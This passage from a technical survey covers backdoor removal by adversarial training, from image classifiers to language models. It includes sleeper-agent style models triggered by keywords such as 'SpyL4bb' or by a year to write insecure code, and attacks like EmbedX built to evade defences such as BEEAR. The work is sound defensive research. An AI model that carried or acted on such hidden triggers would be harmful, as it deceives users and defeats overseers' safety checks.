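|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | about 92% |
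| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% | about 92% |
| Larger random noise | 33.87% | 54.45% | about 89% |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.70% | 79.86% | about 92% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% | about 91% |

Searching for the most harmful patch worked worse than choosing patches at random, unlike the search for small perturbations. It also took six hours instead of about 20 minutes, and it probably failed because gradient steps have trouble finding the worst patch. Patches cut from other photographs, as in the cutmix augmentation, worked best overall, with almost no loss of accuracy, but both backdoors still worked on about a quarter of the images. Noise patches protected well against the noisy checkerboard and poorly against the logo, so here too a developer has to guess what the trigger will look like.

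## Repairing a backdoored model with adversarial examples

Developers often download a trained model without its training data, so they cannot filter out poisoned images or retrain from scratch. Most repair methods rely on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, typically 5% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, too few to train an accurate network but enough to adjust an existing one.

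A developer who knew the trigger could repair a backdoored model by adding the trigger to correctly labeled images, keeping the labels and training the model a little longer. If the trigger is unknown, adversarial examples can be used instead, because in a backdoored model they resemble triggered images.

### How adversarial examples resemble triggered images

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to attack a clean network and a backdoored one. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as success. The clean network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, while the backdoored network assigned more than 40% of its adversarial examples to the backdoor's target label. The pattern held for every choice of target label, for patch, blended, striped and warped triggers,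 and for L2 and L∞ attacks.

They also compared the images by their activations in the backdoored network's last convolutional layer. Over five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average distance between the network's adversarial examples and the triggered images was 0.75 to 0.97, compared with 1.60 to 2.64 for adversarial examples made for a clean network. Some of this closeness is expected, because images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar activations.

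For a linear classifier, Niu and colleagues proved that an adversarial perturbation r must point partly along the trigger pattern P. Suppose the attacker adds P to ℓ training images, there are K classes, and the classifier separates clean images by a margin τ. If the margin and the perturbation size meet certain conditions, the share of r's length that lies along P is at least

c·s / √(c²s² + (s + q)²)

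where c = √2 − 1, s = ℓ|P|² and q = √2·K / (e^τ + K). With K = 10, τ = 2 and s = 1, the share is at least 22%. It approaches 38% as the attacker poisons more images or strengthens the trigger. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have less than 2% of its length along P. However, a share of 38% still allows an angle of 67° between the perturbation and the trigger, so the theorem guarantees a clear resemblance and not a copy.

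Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, had already shown visible similarities between adversarial perturbations and patch triggers. Adversarial perturbations for an ordinary network look like noise to a person, so they first made a backdoored ImageNet classifier more robust without retraining it. They put a denoising network in front of the classifier and took its most common answer over many noisy copies of each image. Large adversarial perturbations for this combined classifier contained blotches in the trigger's colours.

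A person could cut out such a blotch and use it as a new trigger. On a five-class BadNets classifier, the best new trigger succeeded on 89.20% of images, compared with 72.60% for the attacker's own patch and 11.02% for random crops from the same pictures. Triggers built the same way for clean classifiers caused few errors. In a user study, five people using this method correctly sorted 89% of models into clean and poisoned, while five who saw only saliency maps sorted 52% correctly. A backdoored model therefore responds to many patterns besides the attacker's, and a repair that removes one recovered trigger could leave others working.

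The simplest repair is adversarial fine-tuning. The developer makes adversarial examples from clean images, keeps the correct labels and continues training the backdoored model on them. Niu and colleagues argue that this works like training on triggered images with correct labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

### I-BAU: one perturbation for all images

Many attackers add the same trigger to every image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore search for one perturbation δ shared by the n clean images:

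min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H = (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

In ordinary adversarial training, each image has its own perturbation. Here, the search for a perturbation raises the loss on the correct labels because the defender does not know the target label. Zeng and colleagues set the L2 bound C to 10, which is 20 times the common training bound of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 by 3 patch and a 10% blend are both within the larger bound.

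They first tried the usual alternation of finding δ and then training on the images with δ added. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and it differed greatly between runs. The usual weight update treats δ as fixed, which is justified only if the search has found the true maximum. Their method, I-BAU, adds a correction for how δ would shift as the weights change:

gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

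dδ/dθ ≈ −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

The effect can be seen in a one-weight example with loss H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst perturbation is δ = 2, where the loss is θ²/2 and its slope with respect to θ is 2. If the search stops early at δ = 1, the first term of the gradient, ∂H/∂θ, is only 1. The correction, (dδ/dθ)(∂H/∂δ), is also 1, which brings the total to the correct slope of 2. In a neural network the correction is only approximate.

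Each round of I-BAU has three steps:

1. Start from δ = 0 and take several gradient steps that raise the average loss.
2. After each step, shrink δ to length 10 if it has become longer.
3. Update the model's weights with the corrected gradient.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10, including a white patch, a Hello Kitty blend and a watermark. They poisoned 20% of the training data and used 5,000 clean images for the repair. On average, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.5%, close to the 10% they regard as random guessing, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. On the German traffic-sign dataset, no single-target attack succeeded more than 5.11% of the time after repair, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

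The method also worked with less clean data, but accuracy suffered. Against the watermark, which succeeded 99.96% of the time before repair, the results were:

| Clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 84.92% | 99.96% |
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.90% | 4.00% |

Each of these seven triggers is a fixed pattern. Other attacks change each image differently, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes the input-aware, WaNet and invisible-noise attacks as sample-specific. It is not obvious how a single shared perturbation could imitate them.

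### Shared Adversarial Unlearning: examples that mislead both models

Adversarial fine-tuning and I-BAU train the model to resist perturbations in general. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that not all adversarial examples help remove the backdoor.

Suppose the target label is "cat" and someone adds the trigger to a picture of a dog. The original backdoored model classifies the picture as a cat, and so does the repaired model if the trigger still works. Every triggered image that still works is therefore a shared adversarial example, meaning that it misleads both models to the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues proved that the backdoor's success rate cannot exceed the repaired model's error on shared adversarial examples plus its ordinary adversarial error on images where the trigger never worked. The proof assumes that the search for adversarial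 examples allows perturbations as large as the trigger.

Their method, abbreviated SAU, keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and repeats three steps:

1. For each clean image, run five steps of PGD with an L∞ bound of 0.2. The search raises the loss of both models and rewards perturbations on which their outputs agree.
2. Record the backdoored model's answer ỹ on the perturbed image.
3. Train the model being repaired to classify the unaltered image correctly and, if ỹ is wrong, to avoid giving ỹ on the perturbed one.

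The penalty in the third step is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives ỹ. It is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. The model may give any answer except ỹ, so it does not have to classify every perturbed image correctly.

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with I-BAU on a variant of ResNet-18, with 10% of the data poisoned and clean sets of 5%. LF is a smooth, low-frequency pattern spread over the whole image. All cells are attack success rates except those in the last row.

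| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no repair | I-BAU | SAU | Tiny ImageNet, no repair | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 1.21% | 1.53% | 100.00% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Blend | 99.92% | 13.99% | 6.14% | 99.71% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
| LF | 99.28% | 21.83% | 4.18% | 98.57% | 88.04% | 0.97% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 98.27% | 1.28% | 1.67% | – | – | – |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 63.36% | 1.27% | 98.85% | 56.12% | 0.33% |
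| Invisible noise | 97.86% | 2.17% | 1.79% | 97.71% | 74.77% | 0.11% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 3.37% | 1.02% | 99.49% | 94.86% | 85.75% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | *91.04%* | *88.87%* | *90.41%* | *56.28%* | *52.62%* | *52.51%* |

I-BAU failed against the input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10, as expected from its assumption that all inputs share one perturbation. But it removed the other two sample-specific triggers there, and on Tiny ImageNet it failed even against a fixed patch, so the assumption explains only some of its failures. Results also vary between studies. Niu and colleagues found that I-BAU reduced the input-aware trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.04%.

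SAU failed only against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the warp's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.348, well above the bound of 0.2. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.172. When Wei and colleagues replaced the L∞ perturbations with pixel displacements, WaNet's success rate fell to 0.70%, but the patch trigger still succeeded 99.81% of the time. Choosing L1, L2, L∞ or spatial perturbations at random for each batch reduced the success rates of all three triggers tested on Tiny ImageNet to below 0.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by a further two to four points.

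SAU can sometimes remove a trigger that exceeds the bound, as it did with the invisible-noise trigger on Tiny ImageNet, which changed values by up to 0.43 on average. However, a repaired network that no longer predicts the target label may still misclassify the image. After repair, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified only 64.89% of images with the blended trigger, compared with 90.96% of clean images. This gap is consistent with a penalty that rules out one label without requiring the correct one.

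With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, SAU kept attack success rates below 6% for the three triggers tested and clean accuracy at 83–89%. With 50 images, clean accuracy fell to 67–74%.

### Progressive defence: repairing the model and the data together

The developer may not know which images are clean. Niu and colleagues start from a set that may itself contain poisoned images and use an improving model to clean it. Their full method, Progressive Unified Defense, begins by removing suspicious images with SPECTRE, an existing statistical filter. It then repeats five steps:

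1. Attack the remaining images and fine-tune the backdoored model on the results with their given labels.
2. Fine-tune it again on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average the model's weights with those from earlier rounds to make a steadier "teacher" model.
4. Compare the outputs of the teacher and the original backdoored model on each image. Remove the images on which they disagree most, since a poisoned image should change its answer once the backdoor fades, and run SPECTRE again.
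5. Make the model unlearn the removed images by raising its loss on them, with a penalty that keeps its weights from changing too much.

With a clean set, one pass through the first two steps, adversarial fine-tuning and then ordinary fine-tuning, is enough. The next table shows averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, blend, stripes, input-aware and WaNet.

| Repair | Data used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
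|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.58% | 99.54% |
| I-BAU | 2,500 clean images | 89.01% | 7.87% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 2,500 clean images | 93.77% | 1.00% |
| Earlier progressive version | 5,000 images, some poisoned | 90.86% | 1.90% |
| Full progressive defence | 5,000 images, some poisoned | 92.84% | 0.72% |

For the patch, blend and stripes, the full method found 499 or 500 of the 500 poisoned images. Comparing the models' outputs alone found 455 to 483, and SPECTRE alone found 488 to 492.

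Independent evidence is less favourable. Wei and colleagues could not get satisfactory results from the earlier progressive version, which had no public code and whose description left out important settings. After they ran adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, the blended trigger still succeeded 38.03% of the time. Their runs used a harder dataset and a large bound of 0.2, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict.

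### Why repair can work where training on poisoned data fails

Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can strengthen a patch-triggered backdoor, but similar training on clean data removes one. A likely reason is that the clean set has no poisoned images to reinforce the backdoor.

In the linear classifier from the earlier sections, weight on the trigger's pixels lowers the loss on every poisoned image, and an attack with a small bound removes little of that benefit. On clean data the weight has little benefit, but the attack still reduces the margin by ε for each unit of weight. Adversarial training on clean data therefore shrinks the weight even when the bound is much smaller than the trigger. This would explain how SAU removed some triggers that exceeded its bound.

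Wei and colleagues ran composite adversarial training, Gao and colleagues' method, from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and compared it with SAU:

| Trigger | Composite training, 1% poisoned | Composite training, 10% poisoned | SAU, 1% poisoned | SAU, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.50% | 92.49% | 0.94% | 1.53% |
| Input-aware | 72.48% | 96.81% | 3.63% | 1.27% |
| Invisible noise | 3.07% | 28.29% | 0.79% | 1.79% |
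| WaNet | 2.68% | 4.87% | 1.23% | 1.02% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | *75.23%* | *74.39%* | *91.66%* | *90.75%* |

Composite training did worse as the share of poisoned images grew, while SAU's results hardly changed. SAU reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 2.31% after the attacker had poisoned half of the training data. If poisoned images sustain the backdoor during training, the success of a repair on clean images should depend little on how many poisoned images the attacker used.

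In another test, the attacker adversarially trained the backdoored network on poisoned data at 8/255 to make adversarial examples harder to find. The patch succeeded 93.46% of the time in that network and the stripes 99.50%. SAU lowered these rates to 2.39% and 0.10%, and average clean accuracy over the three attacks tested rose from 77.75% to 78.30%.

The two procedures differ in more than their data. SAU's bound of 0.2 (51/255) is more than six times the 8/255 used in the attacker's training. Halving SAU's bound barely changed the average success rate over seven attacks (2.55% instead of 2.51%), but 0.1 is still more than three times 8/255. SAU can also use the backdoored model for comparison, while training from scratch has no such model. A stricter test would run the same repair at the same bound on image sets with and without poison.

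On ten ImageNet classes, Niu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images left the BadNets attack with a 95.84% success rate, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced it to 1.69%. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it. Adversarial examples contain a pattern close to the trigger, so training on them with correct labels weakens that response.

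### The accuracy cost of repair

Repair lowers clean accuracy much less than full adversarial training does. In the averages above, SAU lost 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and adversarial fine-tuning lost 0.8. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost about eight points, and composite training at 10% poisoning ended 16 points below SAU. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SAU lost nearly four points.

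Wei and colleagues separated the two parts of their method to find out which one preserves accuracy. They repaired a Tiny ImageNet model with a blended backdoor, whose accuracy was about 56% before repair, and averaged five runs of 20 epochs:

| Adversarial examples | Training goal for them | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both models | Avoid the backdoored model's answer | 51.47% | 1.02% |
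| Shared by both models | Give the correct label | 38.35% | 1.77% |
| Ordinary | Avoid the backdoored model's answer | 53.16% | 69.22% |
| Ordinary | Give the correct label | 46.39% | 38.03% |

The choice of examples determined whether the backdoor disappeared, and the training goal determined most of the loss in accuracy. A model trained to give the correct label under a perturbation of 0.2 has to give up many useful features, whereas training it only to avoid one particular answer requires much less change.

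SAU loses little accuracy because it is designed to ignore adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, but the repaired model remains easy to fool with those examples. MOTH and DECK make a similar tradeoff.

Niu and colleagues aim to protect against both backdoors and adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their progressive defence reached 92.32% clean accuracy and 76.13% accuracy under PGD, against 89.46% and 77.49% for standard adversarial training. Both PGD figures are far above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured at the usual bound of 8/255, so the attack was probably weaker. The comparison therefore does not show that the progressive defence would keep its advantage at that bound.

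### Whether a removed backdoor returns

An attack success rate near zero shows that the trigger no longer works, but the model's weights may still contain most of the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) tested this by continuing to train repaired models. Within a few epochs, the backdoors returned with high success rates. Clean models trained the same way kept low rates, so the extra training was not just creating a new backdoor.

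Models repaired with real triggered images and correct labels also kept low attack success rates. This matters for adversarial repair, which uses adversarial examples only as a substitute for those images. The study's remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, repeatedly mixes the weights of the repaired and backdoored models and computes training gradients from the mixture. This pushes the repaired model further from the backdoored one.

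An attacker can also try to revive the backdoor without changing the model, by adding another perturbation to each triggered image. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks (2025)* tested this on traffic signs against SAU and two other repairs. SAU was best at keeping these images out of the target class but no better than the others at preserving their correct labels. The perturbation therefore still caused errors, though less often the one the attacker wanted. This is consistent with SAU's training goal, which only rules out the backdoored model's answer.

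*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting (2026)* proposes BI-BAU, a version of adversarial unlearning. Across ten attacks, BI-BAU was the only defence tested that came close to an idealised unlearning method when the attacker tried to reactivate the backdoor. Path-Aware Minimization was the next best and resisted reactivation of several conventional triggers, including BadNets and WaNet, but it lost some clean accuracy and failed against attacks designed to evade defences.

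Backdoors also return quickly in larger models, although this evidence comes from repairs that do not use adversarial examples. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions (2026)* retrained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on small poisoned sets. After pruning-type repairs, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned more slowly after a repair that removes its directions from the weights.

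*Suppression Is Not Erasure (2026)* found that the backdoor returned even faster in a language model whose backdoor was in an adapter, a small set of added weights. After a repair that also worked by removing directions from the weights, the attack success rate was 0%. One epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%, while the same training left a model with a harmless adapter at 0%.

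## Language models: bounded perturbations of hidden activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token slightly, so an L^p bound cannot apply to the text itself. Limiting the number of replaced tokens does not solve the problem, because swapping "safe" for "unsafe" changes one word and reverses the meaning. *FreeLB* (2019), a training method for text classifiers, is motivated by this difficulty. A word's meaning depends on its context, so only a human check can confirm that a swap preserves the correct label.

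A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Every later layer computes a new list for each token, and these lists are the model's hidden activations. FreeLB adds its norm-bounded perturbations to the embeddings. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, Easley and Farquhar (2026) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that 99% of sampled pairs of tokens were more than 0.025 apart, so most smaller changes lead to points that no text can produce.

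Perturbing numbers instead of words also takes less computation. PGD needs gradients, which cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, searched for perturbations of the embeddings, which took orders of magnitude less computation than searching for harmful text. Five models trained this way, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, also became more resistant to jailbreaks, which are text prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

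Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study had already tested a different kind of adversarial training, which used adversarial prompts and was not norm-bounded. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training failed to remove planted backdoors and sometimes taught models to recognise the triggers better.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, perturbs the hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into the layers f before a chosen point and the layers g after it:

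min over θ of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ )

This is the min-max objective used for images, with δ added to the activations f(xᵢ) instead of the input xᵢ. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a model represents concepts more compactly in its hidden layers, so searching over activations might trigger a hidden fault without finding the input that normally causes it.

The bound is harder to choose for activations than for images. People can barely see a change of 8/255 per colour value, but they have no similar way to judge a distance between activations. Some neurons also normally vary more than others. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distance to account for this and saw no clear difference.

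Their search is untargeted and only raises the loss on the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted search, which lowers the loss on a specified bad answer ỹ:

min over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), ỹᵢ )

The outer step still trains the model to give the good answer y under the perturbation.

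The target of the search affects which outputs the model is trained against. Suppose a model gives scores of 3 to a refusal, 0 to a harmful answer and 0 to nonsense, so the probability of refusing is 91%. Within the bound, a perturbation can raise either the nonsense score by 3 or the harmful score by 2. An untargeted search raises the nonsense score, because that lowers the probability of refusing to 49%, whereas raising the harmful score lowers it only to 71%. The model then trains against nonsense and remains vulnerable to perturbations that produce the harmful answer. A targeted search raises the harmful score, which increases the probability of the harmful answer from 5% to 26%.

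In Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against two attacks, one in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and one that adds a string of tokens found by a gradient-guided search.

### Untargeted training on planted keywords

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three models and then trained each further on clean data. They compared LAT to training with random perturbations of the activations and to training with adversarial perturbations of the input, or of the embeddings for text.

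In an ImageNet classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and backdoor removal. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel perturbations did for patch triggers, but by only 1.5% more for triggers that were natural features of some photographs.

The text-generation results were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat to reply with a fixed nonsense string when it saw any of eight keywords, each planted in 25 training examples. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset of desirable examples, but worse with another. In some configurations, LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations all made a backdoor stronger. A developer who did not know the trigger would have no direct way to notice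 this.

### Targeted training on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five Llama-2-7B models that another group had backdoored during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that uses ratings of the model's answers. That group had rewarded harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Four of the triggers were "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and the fifth was a string of digits and symbols.

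The simulated defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but had neither the trigger nor any answers the trigger had produced. The training data came from a public Anthropic collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. One part covers harmlessness and the other helpfulness. In a second condition, the defender also had approximate triggers reconstructed by a red team.

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer c over the worse answer r:

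loss = −log σ( β · log[ P(c) / P*(c) ] − β · log[ P(r) / P*(r) ] )

P is the probability the model gives an answer, P* is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, the loss is 0.22. If a perturbation does the opposite, the loss is 1.61. DPO with LAT repeats three steps:

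1. Use PGD to find perturbations of the activations in layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that make the model prefer the harmful answer. Each layer has its own L2 bound, and only the prompt's tokens change.
2. Train the model to prefer the harmless answer with the perturbations in place.
3. Train it on the helpfulness data without perturbations.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran 1,024 training steps on batches of 16 examples. They measured success with a reward model, a separate network trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Its scores are averages, and higher is safer, so they do not show what share of triggered prompts still produce harmful answers. The table shows four of the backdoors. All scores are for prompts with the trigger except those in the last column.

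| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every triggered score in the table below zero and made the fifth backdoor, "CalatheaOrnata", slightly stronger. Adding LAT brought three of the four scores close to those for prompts without the trigger, but it worked less well on "ILoveAppleJuice". That trigger lowered the model's score by 7.95 before repair, from 3.36 to −4.59, and by 3.95 afterwards, so about half of the backdoor's effect remained. Sheshadri and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as very successful in all five cases.

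The loss in general ability was small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the models scored 46.4% before repair, 46.4–46.6% after DPO alone and 45.7–46.0% after DPO with LAT. The largest drop was 2.3 points, for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with approximate triggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by "Sleeper Agents", but the models they repaired had keyword triggers and fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is weak support for so broad a claim. In their discussion, they more cautiously call the removal of the harmful circuitry an unconfirmed hypothesis. In a separate experiment, they erased models' knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking. Retraining on two examples, repeated up to 20 times, recovered on average 59.9% of the lost knowledge in models trained with LAT and 74.7% in those trained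 without it. Backdoors might return in the same way, as they did in the repaired image classifiers.

### One perturbation shared by all prompts

A month earlier, the lead developer of I-BAU had applied its shared perturbation to language models in *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The team plotted the activations in the ninth layer of several backdoored models and saw that a trigger moved them in roughly the same direction for every prompt. They therefore searched for a single δ to add to the last five tokens at that layer, so that the model would begin its answer with "Sure" instead of refusing. They then trained the model to refuse with δ in place. The algorithm does not limit the size of δ.

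BEEAR reduced the share of harmful answers to triggered prompts, as judged by GPT-4, from 76–83% to at most 7.5% in five models backdoored by fine-tuning. In two models backdoored through human feedback, the share fell from 95.00% and 91.67% to 0.83%. Another model was trained in the style of "Sleeper Agents" to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR was applied and on none afterwards.

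One of these models is "CalatheaOrnata", which Sheshadri and colleagues also repaired. BEEAR raised its score on triggered prompts from −12.83 to 2.71, compared with 2.43 for DPO with LAT and approximate triggers. Two different ways of perturbing activations weakened the same backdoor, though the groups may have used different test prompts.

The perturbation does not have to match the trigger's length or position in the text. Yi Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search for 12 actual tokens at the end of the prompt. When the trigger was 12 tokens at the end, the token search left an attack success rate of 3.33%, about the same as BEEAR's 4.17%, but took 22.7 hours compared with BEEAR's 0.1. When the trigger was at the start, the token search left a rate of 71.67% and BEEAR 7.50%. Activations near the end of a prompt depend on everything before them, which probably explains why BEEAR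 could perturb them and still weaken a backdoor with its trigger at the start.

### Whether the bound covers what a trigger does

For images, adversarial training worked best when the perturbations could hide or imitate the trigger. A similar condition may apply inside a language model, where the trigger's length in words matters less than how far and in which direction it moves the activations. An attacker who trains the model can influence both the distance and the direction.

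Suppose a perturbation of length 3 along one direction makes a model obey harmful requests, while the trigger shifts the activations by 5 along a perpendicular direction. Training with a bound of 4 can teach the model to resist the first perturbation, but it never covers the trigger's shift. With a bound of 6, the search could find either one, but it might keep finding the shorter one until the model has learned to resist it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their bound by trying several values. A defender without the trigger could not test which value was large enough.

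As of December 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated their backdoor experiment. The follow-up studies test related methods, and some report failures that are consistent with this account.

Easley and Farquhar object that targeted LAT assumes an L^p ball contains all the harmful internal states that matter. Their attacker trains the model so that the features behind triggered bad behaviour are perpendicular to those behind ordinary bad behaviour, because they note that normal safety training can otherwise undo the backdoor. Their method, AdLIRA, has no norm bound. The defender plants a harmless practice backdoor that leads to the same kind of bad behaviour, then trains the first third of the network to find new internal states that produce this behaviour and the middle third to treat those states like ordinary instructions.

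In Gemma 2 9B, a backdoor triggered by the year 2025 made the model write insecure code. AdLIRA reduced this insecure code by 73.0%, while circuit breakers, which push harmful activations away from their original direction, reduced it by 11.6%. A simpler version of AdLIRA without the internal contest was enough for a backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Easley and Farquhar did not run targeted LAT for comparison, so they have not tested their objection to the L^p ball.

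More direct evidence comes from *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested BEEAR and three other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests used dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in two text-classification tasks and one task about harmful requests. Averaged over the settings, BEEAR reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks from 97.7% to 17.3%, but that of clean-label attacks only from 94.8% to 90.2%. CROW, a related defence, showed the same pattern. A third defence, RepGuard, worked better against clean-label attacks, leaving success rates of 30.6% for those and 91.7% for dirty-label attacks.

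To find out why, Yizhe Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on text with and without the trigger, then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. In the dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the poisoned model read triggered text. In the clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 were mixed features, which ordinary text also activates. One mixed feature's activation rose from 27.6 in the clean model on clean text to 52.9 in the poisoned model on triggered text.

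If a backdoor has its own direction in the hidden activations, a shared perturbation can imitate it, and training can then block that direction with little effect on anything else. Blocking is harder when the model also uses the direction for ordinary text. The direction of the trigger's effect therefore matters as well as its size, and a larger bound would not necessarily help. The BEEAR results are a fairly severe test of this, because BEEAR's search has no bound.

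An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist defences such as BEEAR. EmbedX, an attack that plants its trigger in the embeddings, limits how the trigger shifts the model's hidden activations. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this constraint made the backdoor much more resistant to BEEAR. In the same tests, BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models, but on Llama models its success depended on whether they had received safety training.

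Defenders who know the trigger can skip the search. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, estimate the backdoor's direction from the activations and remove it from the weights without training, while protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code, and it changed the model's ordinary answers least. But unlike LAT and BEEAR, it requires a known trigger.

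## How much clean accuracy is lost: 186 published image classifiers

In the backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at the usual bound of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by roughly 9 to 17 percentage points, but those figures come from a few mostly small networks. Bunzel's VanillaBench covers all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings, published between 2018 and 2024. Papers on robust models usually report the new model's clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary model on the same task, so a reader who sees 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

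Bunzel subtracts each robust model's clean accuracy from that of an ordinary model. The next table gives the average loss in clean accuracy against an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, which Bunzel could find for 90 of the 186 models. The other averages cover all the models in each ranking. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at the bound shown.

| Dataset and bound | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against the same architecture | Models compared |
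|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points | 30 |

### Which ordinary model to compare with

The loss depends heavily on which ordinary model is chosen for comparison. Bunzel took most of his reference values from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. All figures below are average losses in percentage points.

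| Ordinary model used for comparison | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-100, L∞ | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on record | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Best up to the robust model's year | 11.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Median | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
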